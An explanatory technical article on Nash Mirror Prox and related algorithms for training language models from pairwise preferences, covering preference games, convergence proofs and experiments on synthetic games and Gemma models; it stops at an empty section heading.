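# Nash Mirror Prox: faster convergence in Nash learning from human feedback

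## The preference game and the Nash-MD algorithm

Nash Mirror Prox (NashMP) is an algorithm for training a language model on pairwise preferences, which are judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Most methods of this kind first convert the judgments into a numerical score for each response, then train the model to produce high-scoring responses. NashMP doesn't use scores. It treats training as a game in which two models compete to produce the response people prefer, and it searches for the game's equilibrium. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, a preprint of 26 May 2025. Two of its eight authors, Daniele Calandriello of Google DeepMind and Michal Valko, had also co-written *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced this kind of training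 and an earlier algorithm for it, Nash-MD.

The eight authors have since rewritten their paper around a related method and renamed it *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, under the same arXiv entry. Valko's bibliography lists the new version as a 2026 Conference on Learning Theory paper, but it does not appear in the published proceedings, PMLR's *The Thirty Ninth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2026), and the authors' own copy is labeled "Preprint". In a talk on 18 June 2026, Valko still used the old title and listed no venue. Both versions are best treated as preprints.

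### Why a single score can fail

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response y and outputs a number r(y). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high numbers. To connect scores with comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model:

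P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores matters. A difference of log 9, about 2.2, gives the higher-scored response a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. Under Bradley-Terry, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would all have to equal log 9. But those differences sum to zero whatever the scores are, so no scores fit. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a probability of 0.5 for each of these wins instead of 0.9.

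Collective preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If three equally large groups of people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of all the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No mixture of consistent rankings can push all three figures above two thirds at once. The 0.9 in the example is therefore exaggerated for clarity, and would require some people whose own preferences form a cycle. Psychologists have long argued over how common such people are.

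Whenever Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, the fitted scores also depend on which responses the annotators saw, as Munos and colleagues prove. If B turns up twice as often as A or C in the example, A receives the top score because it had more chances to beat B. A model trained to maximize that score would always answer A, and would lose to C nine times in ten.

Even when preferences contain no cycles, earning a high average score and winning comparisons are different goals once something restricts the policy, as a penalty for moving away from a starting model does. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with scores 0, log 9 and log 2, with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They allow only policies that choose the lowest-scoring response exactly twice as often as the highest-scoring one. The allowed policy with the best average score mixes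 those two responses, but the middle response beats that mixture with probability 50/99, just over half.

The same paper gives modest evidence that the Bradley-Terry assumption reduces accuracy on real data. On human comparisons of summaries, a reward model matched the annotators' choices about 76% of the time at its peak. A preference model of the same size, which takes both responses as input together and estimates P(y ≻ y′) directly, reached about 78%.

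### The game and its equilibrium

A policy, such as a language model, gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Given a preference model, let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a response drawn from policy π beats one drawn from policy π′, averaged over prompts. In the preference game, one player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π′), while the other chooses π′ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). Because the game is symmetric and the payoffs sum to one, it has an equilibrium in which both players choose the same policy, and no opponent beats that policy more than half the time. Dudík and colleagues (2015) developed this formulation for dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. They called the equilibrium policy a von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models and called it Nash learning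 from human feedback (NLHF).

In the three-response example, the von Neumann winner chooses each response one third of the time. Let a policy choose A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent who always answers A, it wins with probability 0.5 + 0.4(c − b), so it wins at least half the time only if c ≥ b. The same requirement gives a ≥ c against an opponent who always answers B, and b ≥ a against one who always answers C. All three conditions hold only when a = b = c = 1/3.

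Small errors in the data change this solution far less than they change the reward-based one. Suppose A's win rate over B rises from 0.90 to 0.91 and the other rates stay the same. With balanced comparisons, Bradley-Terry now ranks A slightly ahead, and a policy that maximizes the score always answers A. The von Neumann winner moves only to about 0.331 for A, 0.331 for B and 0.339 for C. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a single favorite response does. That is partly a value judgment, since a user who asks once still gets one response, and most people may prefer another.

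Language-model training adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The preference model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and the reference policy has abilities worth keeping. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y)), which is zero only when the two distributions agree. With a weight β > 0 on the penalty, the payoff becomes

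P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖ref) + β KL(π′‖ref).

Each player's payoff is reduced by a penalty for its own departure from the reference and increased by the other player's penalty, so the payoffs still sum to one. The exploitability gap of a policy π is how far its payoff falls below one half against the worst possible opponent, or ½ − min P_β(π ≻ π′), with the minimum taken over all opponents π′. The gap is zero at the equilibrium. Without the penalty, a policy that always answers A has a gap of 0.4, because its win rate against C is 0.1.

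The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Without it, the game can have many equilibria. For example, if two responses always tie, every mixture of them is a von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness by supposing that two equilibria exist. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by shifting slightly towards another policy, including the one it plays in the other equilibrium. If we add up these conditions for both players and both equilibria, the preference terms cancel, because one player's win is the other's loss. This leaves −β times a sum of KL divergences between the two equilibria. The conditions require this quantity to be at least zero, so every divergence must be zero and the two equilibria must be the same.

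If the reference policy chooses A, B and C equally often, the regularized equilibrium in the example stays at one third each for every β. If the reference instead chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter each, with β = 0.1, the equilibrium becomes roughly 0.36, 0.27 and 0.37. The penalty raises A's weight, and C, which beats A, ends up with slightly more weight than A.

### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

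Nash-MD starts from some policy and repeatedly improves it by mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to probability distributions. The policy after t iterations is πₜ, and the learning rate is αₜ. Each iteration has two parts.

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference: mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − αₜβ) · ref(y)^(αₜβ). This averages the log-probabilities of the two policies and then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one.
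2. Improve against that mixture without moving far from it: choose πₜ₊₁ to maximize αₜ P(π ≻ mₜ) − KL(π‖mₜ). The solution has a closed form, πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · exp(αₜ P(y ≻ mₜ)), so a response gains probability according to how often it beats the mixture.

Suppose the three-response example has a uniform reference, β = 0.1, αₜ = 5 and a current policy of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on A, B and C. The mixture is about 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. A wins against the mixture 50% of the time, B 35% and C 65%. The new policy is about 0.52, 0.09 and 0.39, so the update reduces the KL distance from the equilibrium from 0.51 to 0.25.

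The main theorem of Munos and colleagues bounds this distance. With π⋆ for the regularized equilibrium, every iteration satisfies

KL(π⋆‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − αₜβ) KL(π⋆‖πₜ) + 2αₜ².

The proof also explains why the opponent is mₜ rather than πₜ. Mixing in the reference policy pulls πₜ towards it and shrinks the old error by the factor 1 − αₜβ, but adds penalty terms that involve mₜ. The mirror-descent step contributes a preference term, and because the opponent is mₜ, that term combines with the penalties into exactly ½ − P_β(π⋆ ≻ mₜ). This cannot be positive, since the equilibrium policy π⋆ scores at least ½ against any opponent. That leaves only the 2αₜ² term, which comes from taking a step of finite size.

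That leftover sets the speed. With a constant learning rate α, the bound never falls below 2α/β, so the learning rate has to shrink as training goes on. Munos and colleagues choose αₜ = 2/(β(t + 2)) and obtain, after T iterations,

KL(π⋆‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

At β = 0.1 the right-hand side is 800/(T + 1), so guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes about 80,000 iterations, and each further halving of the error doubles that number. NashMP's bound shrinks geometrically instead. The Nash-MD bound is a worst case and is often very loose. For example, the learning rate of 5 in the worked step is the scheduled value at t = 2, where the theorem guarantees only that the next error will be at most 200. The bound's strength is that its constant does not depend on the number of possible responses or on how improbable the reference policy makes some of them. Munos and colleagues cite an algorithm by Shani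 and colleagues (2024) that uses the same penalty but plays against the current policy. Its proven convergence speed depends on the inverse of the smallest nonzero probability under the reference policy, and that inverse is enormous for whole paragraphs of text.

The theorem concerns last-iterate convergence, meaning the convergence of π_T, the policy that training ends with. Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all policies during training approaches equilibrium. In the example, such a method could favor A, then C, then B, and keep circling. The average would come close to one third each, but the current policy would always be easy to beat. This hardly matters for a small game, where a computer can store the average, but playing the average policy of a language model means keeping many full copies of the network and picking one at random for each response.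 Averaging the copies' weights into a single network takes less storage, but the network is nonlinear in its weights, so the result need not behave like the average policy. Nash-MD needs only the current model and the reference, both during training and for choosing its opponent.

### The summarization experiment

The theorem assumes a table with one probability for every response, together with exact win rates, and neither exists for a language model. Munos and colleagues therefore used a looser variant, Nash-MD-PG, in their experiment. The current model writes one response, the mixture writes another, a preference model compares them, and the current model is updated with a single gradient step. Sampling whole responses from the geometric mixture is infeasible, so the variant mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time. This gives a somewhat different distribution, and the paper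 does not analyze the difference. The variant also allows the reference policy's share of the mixture to be set anywhere from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (always playing against the reference).

The task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 92,820 human comparisons, supplied the training signal. All policies started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for 10,000 steps. Google's PaLM 2 Large then judged each pair of policies on 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. Every trained policy beat the starting model at least 94% of the time. Against the RLHF baseline and against self-play, the win rates were:

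| Share of reference in the opponent | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | – |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (reference only) | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The policy trained with a share of 0.125 beat every other policy in the comparison. Munos and colleagues conclude that shares from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently outperform self-play, but at 0.25 the advantage is within the margin of error. The shares on either side of 0.25 did better, which suggests that some of the variation comes from the training runs and not from the share. The collapse at high shares is much clearer, because a policy that trains mostly against a weak, fixed opponent learns little about beating strong ones. The RLHF baseline used a heavier penalty (0.05 against 0.008)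 and a reward model instead of a preference model, and Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment does not establish which approach is better.

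## The Nash Mirror Prox update and why it converges geometrically

Nash-MD must shrink its learning rate because each step leaves an error of up to 2α². NashMP removes this error by computing each step twice, the second time with a better guess of the opponent, so it can keep its learning rate constant. The May 2025 version of the paper by Tiapkin and colleagues gives the exact algorithm and its proof, which covers a single prompt and a finite list of responses.

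### The proximal point step

NashMP approximates the proximal point method, which goes back to Martinet (1970). The method replaces one hard problem with a series of easier ones, each with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous solution. In the preference game, if πₖ is the policy after k steps, the next step finds the equilibrium of the regularized game with an added penalty, of weight β/η, on each player's KL divergence from πₖ. A larger η makes the penalty lighter and the step longer.

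At an equilibrium each player's policy is the best response to the other's, so the new policy satisfies

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ ref(y)^(η/(1+η)) · πₖ(y)^(1/(1+η)) · exp(η/(β(1+η)) · P(y ≻ πₖ₊₁)).

The first two factors mix the reference with the current policy, and the third favors responses that beat the new policy. This step divides the KL distance from the regularized equilibrium by at least 1 + η, however large η is. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) proves this for two-player games with a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference.

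πₖ₊₁ appears on both sides of the formula, so computing the new policy requires its win rates, which depend on the policy itself. Solving this equation exactly can be as hard as solving the original game.

### Two half-steps

NashMP breaks the circle by forecasting the new policy. Each iteration has two half-steps.

1. Respond to the current policy: choose hₖ to minimize P(πₖ ≻ π) + β KL(π‖ref) + (β/η) KL(π‖πₖ).
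2. Return to πₖ and respond to the forecast: choose πₖ₊₁ to minimize P(hₖ ≻ π) + β KL(π‖ref) + (β/η) KL(π‖πₖ).

The second half-step uses hₖ only as the opponent and still penalizes distance from πₖ. Both half-steps have the closed form above, with P(y ≻ πₖ) in the exponent for the first and P(y ≻ hₖ) for the second, so neither depends on the policy it computes.

The three-response example now has a reference that chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We set β = 0.5 and η = 1, and start from the reference. With these values, each half-step multiplies a response's reference probability by the exponential of its win rate, then rescales the probabilities. Against the reference, A wins 58% of the time, B 30% and C 62%, which gives the forecast in the second row below. Against the forecast, the win rates are 55%, 29% and 66%, which give the third row.

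| Policy | A | B | C | KL distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (start) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.0275 |
| After the first half-step | 0.645 | 0.244 | 0.112 | 0.0078 |
| After the full iteration | 0.637 | 0.244 | 0.118 | 0.0062 |
| Exact proximal point step | 0.636 | 0.246 | 0.118 | 0.0066 |
| Regularized equilibrium | 0.647 | 0.207 | 0.146 | 0 |

The second half-step corrects the first. The forecast gives more weight to A, which makes C, the response that beats A, more attractive. The full iteration is within 0.002 of the exact proximal point step on every response.

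The last row satisfies π⋆(y) ∝ ref(y) · exp(−P(π⋆ ≻ y)/β). Lemma 2 states this formula correctly, but its proof omits the minus sign. Without it, the formula would favor responses that lose to π⋆. The error does not affect the convergence theorem.

### The term that Nash-MD omits

Tiapkin and colleagues also rewrite Nash-MD as two half-steps. If its learning rate is α, set η = αβ/(1 − αβ). One iteration then becomes:

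1. Choose mₖ to minimize β KL(π‖ref) + (β/η) KL(π‖πₖ).
2. Choose πₖ₊₁ to minimize P(mₖ ≻ π) + β KL(π‖ref) + (β/η) KL(π‖πₖ).

The second line is the same as NashMP's except for the opponent. The first line lacks the preference term P(πₖ ≻ π), so its solution is the geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. Nash-MD therefore forecasts its next policy without using preferences.

This matters most near the end of training. If NashMP starts at the equilibrium, its forecast is also the equilibrium, so the policy does not change. Nash-MD's mixture moves towards the reference, so the policy responds to an opponent that is not the equilibrium. With β = 0.5 and η = 1, one Nash-MD iteration moves the example from its equilibrium to (0.656, 0.203, 0.141). With a constant learning rate, the policy settles near (0.665, 0.198, 0.137). Shrinking the learning rate removes this bias but makes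 the steps ever shorter. NashMP avoids the bias by computing a second set of win rates in every iteration.

### The convergence proof

The main theorem assumes β ≤ ½, η ≤ 2β and a start at the reference policy. After K iterations,

KL(π⋆‖π_K) ≤ (1 + η)^(−K) / (2β).

The factor 1/(2β) bounds the starting distance. The equilibrium policy scores at least one half against any opponent, including the reference, so P(π⋆ ≻ ref) − β KL(π⋆‖ref) ≥ ½. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL divergence is at most 1/(2β).

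It remains to show that each iteration divides the distance by at least 1 + η. Multiply the quantity that a half-step minimizes by η/β, and call the result G:

G(π) = (η/β) P(opponent ≻ π) + η KL(π‖ref) + KL(π‖πₖ).

If π⁺ minimizes G, then any other policy μ satisfies G(μ) − G(π⁺) ≥ (1 + η) KL(μ‖π⁺). The geometric rate comes from the factor 1 + η, which is the combined weight of the two penalties.

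The proof uses this inequality twice. For the first half-step it compares hₖ with μ = πₖ₊₁, and for the second it compares πₖ₊₁ with μ = π⋆. The penalties on πₖ₊₁ enter the two inequalities with opposite signs, so they cancel when we add the inequalities. Rearranging gives

(1 + η) KL(π⋆‖πₖ₊₁) ≤ KL(π⋆‖πₖ) − (η/β)[½ − P_β(hₖ ≻ π⋆)] + (η/β)E − KL(hₖ‖πₖ) − (1 + η) KL(πₖ₊₁‖hₖ).

The bracket cannot be negative, because no policy scores more than one half against π⋆. The term E is the cost of using a forecast:

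E = Σ (πₖ(y) − hₖ(y)) · P(y ≻ y′) · (πₖ₊₁(y′) − hₖ(y′)), summed over all pairs y, y′.

If the forecast were perfect, hₖ would equal πₖ₊₁ and E would be zero. Otherwise E is a product of two differences, which makes it small when the policy moves little. Each difference sums to zero over the responses, so subtracting ½ from every preference probability leaves E unchanged. The remaining entries are at most ½ in size, so

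|E| ≤ ½ · ‖πₖ − hₖ‖₁ · ‖πₖ₊₁ − hₖ‖₁,

where ‖p − q‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. Pinsker's inequality states that ‖p − q‖₁² ≤ 2 KL(p‖q). Together with ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2, it gives

|E| ≤ ½ KL(hₖ‖πₖ) + ½ KL(πₖ₊₁‖hₖ).

If η ≤ 2β, then (η/β)E is at most the sum of these two divergences. The main inequality already subtracts both, so they offset the term added by the forecast, leaving (1 + η) KL(π⋆‖πₖ₊₁) ≤ KL(π⋆‖πₖ). This argument doesn't use the condition β ≤ ½, which only simplifies constants elsewhere in the theorem.

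In the worked example, η equals 2β, the largest value the theorem allows. At this value, the theorem guarantees that one iteration at least halves the distance, and in the example the distance falls by a factor of 4.4.

A small KL distance does not by itself guarantee a small exploitability gap, because the KL penalty can change sharply where probabilities are close to zero. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore bound the gap separately, for the forecast policy h_K:

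gap(h_K) ≤ (1 + η)^(−K)/(2η) + √((1 + η)^(−K)/(ηβ)).

The square root halves the exponent, so the gap still shrinks geometrically, but each extra digit of accuracy takes about twice as many iterations. With η = 2β, reaching a gap of ε takes at most about ((1 + β)/β) · log(2/(εβ)) iterations.

### Iterations, queries and the number of responses

The two methods' worst-case guarantees differ most when the penalty is light. At β = 0.01, Nash-MD's bound guarantees a KL distance of 0.01 after 8 million iterations, and NashMP's does so after 431. At β = 0.1, the same target takes 80,000 iterations for Nash-MD and 35 for NashMP. Halving the target at β = 0.01 doubles Nash-MD's iteration count and adds about 35 iterations to NashMP's.

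Each NashMP iteration makes two queries to the preference model, so 431 iterations take 862 queries. Each query returns the exact win rate of every possible response against the current opponent, whereas a human comparison gives one yes-or-no judgment about one pair. Estimating a single win rate to a standard error of 0.01 can take 2,500 such judgments, and a language model has far too many possible responses to list. The theorem is therefore little help in estimating how much human feedback the training needs, which depends on how well sampled gradients can replace the exact half-steps.

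The KL bound does not depend on Y, the number of possible responses. The corresponding result for the original game, without a penalty, does. To approximate a von Neumann winner, Tiapkin and colleagues take a uniform reference and set β = ε/(2 log Y), light enough that the penalty changes the gap by at most ε/2. The number of iterations is then at most

(8 log Y/ε) · log(8 log Y/ε).

For 100 responses and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 30,000 iterations. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so log Y grows in proportion to length. With 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log Y is about 1,082 and the bound is about 12 million iterations. A uniform reference would also be useless for a language model, since almost all its responses would be gibberish.

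### Earlier results with the same update

Most other NLHF algorithms aim at the same regularized equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, so they can be compared on the same terms. The most similar to NashMP is the algorithm in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025), which appeared two months earlier and also computes a forecast, returns to the starting policy and responds to the forecast. Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish the two methods by noting that EGPO updates the parameters of a softmax (unnormalized log-probabilities), while NashMP updates the policy itself. But with exact win rates and a separate parameter for each response, the two updates are identical when EGPO's learning rate λ satisfies λβ = η/(1 + η).

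EGPO's theorem requires λ ≤ 1/(β + 2Y + 1), so its guaranteed progress per iteration shrinks as the number of responses, Y, grows. This dependence comes from the proof, where Zhou and colleagues bound the preference matrix by its largest row sum, which can be as large as Y, even though its largest entry would be enough. However, their theorem covers noisy win rates. Independent noise of variance σ² leaves the linear rate intact and adds at most 4σ² log(3Y)/β to the expected KL distance.

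NashMP and EGPO use an update that Cen, Wei and Chi introduced in 2021 as the "predictive update", proving that its last iterate converges linearly. Zhou and colleagues present EGPO as an extension of that work, while the May 2025 NashMP paper does not cite it. The 2021 theorem allows a learning rate of up to 1/(β + 2a), where a is the largest absolute value in the payoff matrix. Subtracting ½ from every preference probability doesn't change the update and makes a at most ½, so the distance shrinks like (1 + β)^(−K). NashMP's theorem gives (1 + 2β)^(−K), so it needs about half as many iterations to reach the same distance.

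The earlier theorem assumes a uniform reference, but its argument extends to others. A different reference adds terms to the payoff that depend on only one player's response, and these cancel in products of differences such as E. The geometric rate was already known, so NashMP's analysis adds fairly modest improvements for the exact algorithm. It allows a step twice as long, treats any reference policy explicitly, and bounds the starting distance by 1/(2β), whereas Cen and colleagues use a bound that grows with log Y.

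Nemirovski's original Mirror Prox algorithm (2004) applies the forecast to the whole gradient, including any regularization. NashMP instead applies it only to the payoff and handles the regularization exactly, as Cen and colleagues point out their own update does.

### Other rates, and what remains open

Linear convergence does not require a forecast. Magnetic mirror descent, the basis of Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO; Wang and colleagues, 2024), takes only the first half-step and continues from there. Zhou and colleagues list MPO as linearly convergent, like EGPO, but the permitted step size makes a large difference. Without a second half-step, the error term depends on the policy's distance from the equilibrium, which can stay large even when the policy moves little, so the same inequalities guarantee convergence only for η up to 4β², compared with 2β for NashMP.

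The table shows what each bound gives for the earlier target, a KL distance of 0.01 at β = 0.01, with a starting distance of at most 1/(2β).

| Algorithm and analysis | Bound shrinks like | Iterations | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | 1/(β²T) | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| EGPO with 100 responses (Zhou and colleagues) | (1 − β/(β + 2Y + 1))^K | 171,000 | 342,000 |
| One half-step only, as in magnetic mirror descent | (1 + 4β²)^(−K) | 21,300 | 21,300 |
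| Predictive update (Cen and colleagues) | (1 + β)^(−K) | 856 | 1,712 |
| NashMP (Tiapkin and colleagues) | (1 + 2β)^(−K) | 431 | 862 |

EGPO, the predictive update and NashMP are the same algorithm when the updates are exact, so the differences between their rows come entirely from the proofs.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison lists weaker guarantees for two other methods. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) converges at a rate of about 1/T, under an unverified assumption that the policy never moves far from the reference. The comparison lists no rate for Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO) in the regularized game. In the original game, ONPO needs about 1/ε iterations, but the guarantee covers only the average of all policies during training.

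In a newer analysis, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) relate the convergence rate to how cyclic the preferences are. They define δ as the largest error in the best approximation of the table of win probabilities by a sum of two scores, one for each response. δ is zero if win probabilities are exactly linear in score differences, 0.4 in the three-response cycle, and never more than ½. In each iteration of their algorithm, one player responds fully to the other, who then takes a penalized step. The algorithm's KL distance shrinks by a factor of 1 + (β/δ)² per iteration.

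Koriyama and Liang's guarantee is sharper than NashMP's only when δ is below √(β/2), or about 0.07 at β = 0.01, although they describe it as sharper than earlier guarantees, including NashMP's. In the three-response cycle, their bound guarantees reaching the target after about 13,600 iterations, while NashMP's guarantees it after 431. NashMP's proof can also use a small δ. The part of the preferences that the scores explain cancels in E, so δ can replace the ½ in the bound on E, and the permitted step grows from 2β to β/δ. With that change, Koriyama and Liang's rate is better only when δ is smaller than β. In that case, their algorithm converges even without a penalty for leaving the previous policy.

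For the original game, *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves linear convergence without a KL penalty. It analyzes optimistic multiplicative weights, which uses one fewer query per iteration by reusing the previous forecast's win rates. Cen and colleagues warn that earlier linear rates of this kind required a unique equilibrium and could become much worse as the number of responses grew.

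NashMP's iteration count grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, apart from a logarithmic factor. Tiapkin and colleagues knew of no lower bound for this setting, so they leave open whether another algorithm could do better with the same exact queries.

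## Experiments on matrix games and language models

A neural network cannot compute NashMP's two half-steps exactly, so the experiments test a practical substitute. The model takes one gradient step per batch, with penalties for moving away from both the reference policy and a target policy. The target policy is a slowly averaged copy of the model, and it takes the place of πₖ, the previous policy in the proximal point step. Tiapkin and colleagues first tested this on a synthetic game, where they could calculate the exploitability gap, and then on language models, where they reported only win rates. For the 2026 revision, they ran new versions of both tests with Nash Prox, the revision's practical algorithm, in which the model competes against itself with penalties towards the same two policies.

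### A game with 100 responses

In the synthetic game a "prompt" is a 2×2 matrix Θ of random numbers, and the policy chooses among 100 responses. Two fixed random matrices U and V, each with 100 rows and two columns, turn the prompt into a table A = UΘVᵀ of rank 2. The win probabilities are

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(A(y, y′) − A(y′, y)).

The experiment deliberately uses preference probabilities that no set of scores can reproduce, so the Bradley-Terry model does not hold. The policy is a network with three layers and 128 hidden units that takes the four numbers in Θ and outputs a probability for each of the 100 responses. The reference policy is uniform and β is 0.01. With only 100 responses, a program can find the best opponent for any policy.

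The 2025 version compared NashMP with Nash-MD, EGPO, plain mirror descent, Online IPO and Online DPO, in runs of up to 50,000 steps with 10 random seeds. Online IPO and Online DPO both learn from comparisons between the model's own responses, but only Online DPO assumes Bradley-Terry scores. NashMP overtook Online IPO after about 1,000 steps.

The best averaging rate κ, the fraction by which the target policy moves towards the model at each update, was smaller for longer runs. Tiapkin and colleagues tested κ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with η set to 2β, the theorem's limit. The target takes about 1/κ updates to catch up with the model, so they count each such stretch as one proximal point step. In 1,000 updates, κ = 0.1 gives about 100 rough proximal steps, while κ = 0.001 gives a single, more accurate one. They also tried a schedule, κ = 10/(k + 10) at update k, which takes many rough steps early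 and fewer, more accurate ones later. By the same count, it completes about 46 proximal steps in the first 1,000 updates and only 39 more in the next 49,000.

For the revision, Tiapkin and colleagues used 25 seeds and searched over five learning rates for the baselines, which makes the comparison fairer. They set the penalty for departing from the target policy to 10β, equivalent to η = 0.1, and let κ shrink as 1/(0.3t + 1) at update t. Nash Prox reached a smaller gap than Online IPO, Online DPO, EGPO and Nash-MD, and Online DPO diverged. Copying the model into the target policy every 10, 100 or 1,000 updates worked less well than gradual averaging.

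EGPO's result is directly relevant to NashMP because the two methods' exact updates are equivalent. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that EGPO's two half-steps were not enough to stabilize a neural network. The practical version of NashMP uses a slow-moving target policy instead of the half-steps, so the experiments support using that target policy but offer little support for Mirror Prox itself.

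A smaller test in the revision uses rock-paper-scissors, where each response beats the next with certainty. The reference chooses the three responses with probabilities 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06, and β is again 0.01. This penalty is light enough that the equilibrium is far from the reference, near (0.346, 0.317, 0.337). EGPO and Nash Prox both followed steadier paths than Online IPO. EGPO did better early and Nash Prox later, although the plots for sampled gradients show only one run of each method.

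The gap rose at times for all three methods, including Nash Prox. In the 100-response game, Tiapkin and colleagues treat similar rises as directly demonstrating that Online IPO needs a sufficiently large β to converge. The rises don't demonstrate this, because a gap can rise for a while and still shrink to zero. Their own convergence proof does require a large enough β, but elsewhere in the revision they leave open whether convergence itself does.

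### Fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B

The 2025 language-model experiment used Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example conversations, then used the result as both the starting point for each method and the reference model. Each method made one pass through 60,000 prompts in batches of 128, or about 467 updates. In NashMP training, the model generated two responses of at most 256 tokens to each prompt, and a 2-billion-parameter preference model estimated the probability that the first was better. A 9-billion-parameter judge model then compared the trained models on 5,000 other prompts.

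Tiapkin and colleagues report these win rates, with margins of three standard errors:

| Opponent | NashMP against opponent | Opponent against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.2% ± 0.8 | – |
| Nash-MD | 64.0% ± 1.2 | 80.3% |
| Online DPO | 56.1% ± 1.2 | 83.8% |
| Regularized self-play | 53.8% ± 1.2 | 84.6% |
| Online IPO | 52.9% ± 1.2 | 84.5% |

Regularized self-play is NashMP without the target policy, so the 53.8% comes closest to measuring what the target policy adds. The comparison is imperfect because the hyperparameter search chose β = 0.001 for self-play and β = 0.0001 for NashMP. NashMP also had a penalty of weight 0.001 towards the target policy, so the total weights almost match, but NashMP could drift further from the reference over time. This probably mattered little in so short a run. Online IPO, which used β = 0.0001, follows the same average gradient as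 regularized self-play, up to scaling, and the two nearly tied, with 50.4% for Online IPO.

The large win over Nash-MD is harder to interpret. In the summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues, the best Nash-MD setting beat self-play 59% of the time, but here regularized self-play beat Nash-MD 60% of the time. The experiments differ in their models, tasks and implementations, any of which could have reversed the order.

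The choice of κ mattered about as much as the choice among the better methods. Tiapkin and colleagues found that NashMP with κ = 0.1 won 53.4% of comparisons against κ = 0.5 and 51.5% against κ = 0.01. They think κ = 0.5 did worse because each proximal step then gets only about two gradient updates, which makes it inaccurate.

The smaller leads are uncertain for several reasons. The margins in the table reflect the sampling of test prompts, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs of the same method is unknown. The search for settings covered 18 combinations for NashMP, 12 for Nash-MD and six for each other method, which gave NashMP more chances of a lucky result. The 9B judge both selected the settings and scored the final comparison, and the paper describes no separate set of prompts for the selection. Every selected learning rate was the lowest one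 tried, so better settings may lie outside the range searched.

The judge is not very independent of the training signal either. Tiapkin and colleagues trained it on the same comparison data and with the same procedure as the 2B preference model, so a response that exploits an error in one may also score well under the other. Valko's slides describe the tasks as instruction-following, coding and math, but the reported results don't show whether the code ran or the answers were correct.

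NashMP's target policy requires memory for another copy of the model but adds little running time. On eight A100 GPUs, training and evaluation took about 9.5 hours for most methods and about 24 hours for Nash-MD.

### How far the settings were from the theorem

With β = 0.0001, the convergence theorem allows η up to 0.0002. The experiment used η = 0.1, 500 times larger. Within the theorem's limit, the bound on the KL distance would have shrunk by only about 9% in the available time (467 exact iterations), from 5,000 to roughly 4,550. In preliminary runs, Tiapkin and colleagues found that η = β made the model overly conservative, because the penalty towards the target policy then has a weight of 1. With η = 0.1, the two penalties add up to 11β, or 0.0011, close to what the baselines used.

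The limit on η applies to NashMP's two half-steps, whereas exact proximal point steps converge for any η. With κ = 0.1, however, the 467 updates correspond to only about 47 proximal steps. Even if the network had solved each step exactly, the bound would have ended just under 60, and in practice each step consisted of about ten noisy gradient updates. The theorem therefore cannot explain the win rates. The experiment also did not measure convergence speed, since it compared only the final models after one pass through the same prompts.

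### Gemma-3-4B in the revision

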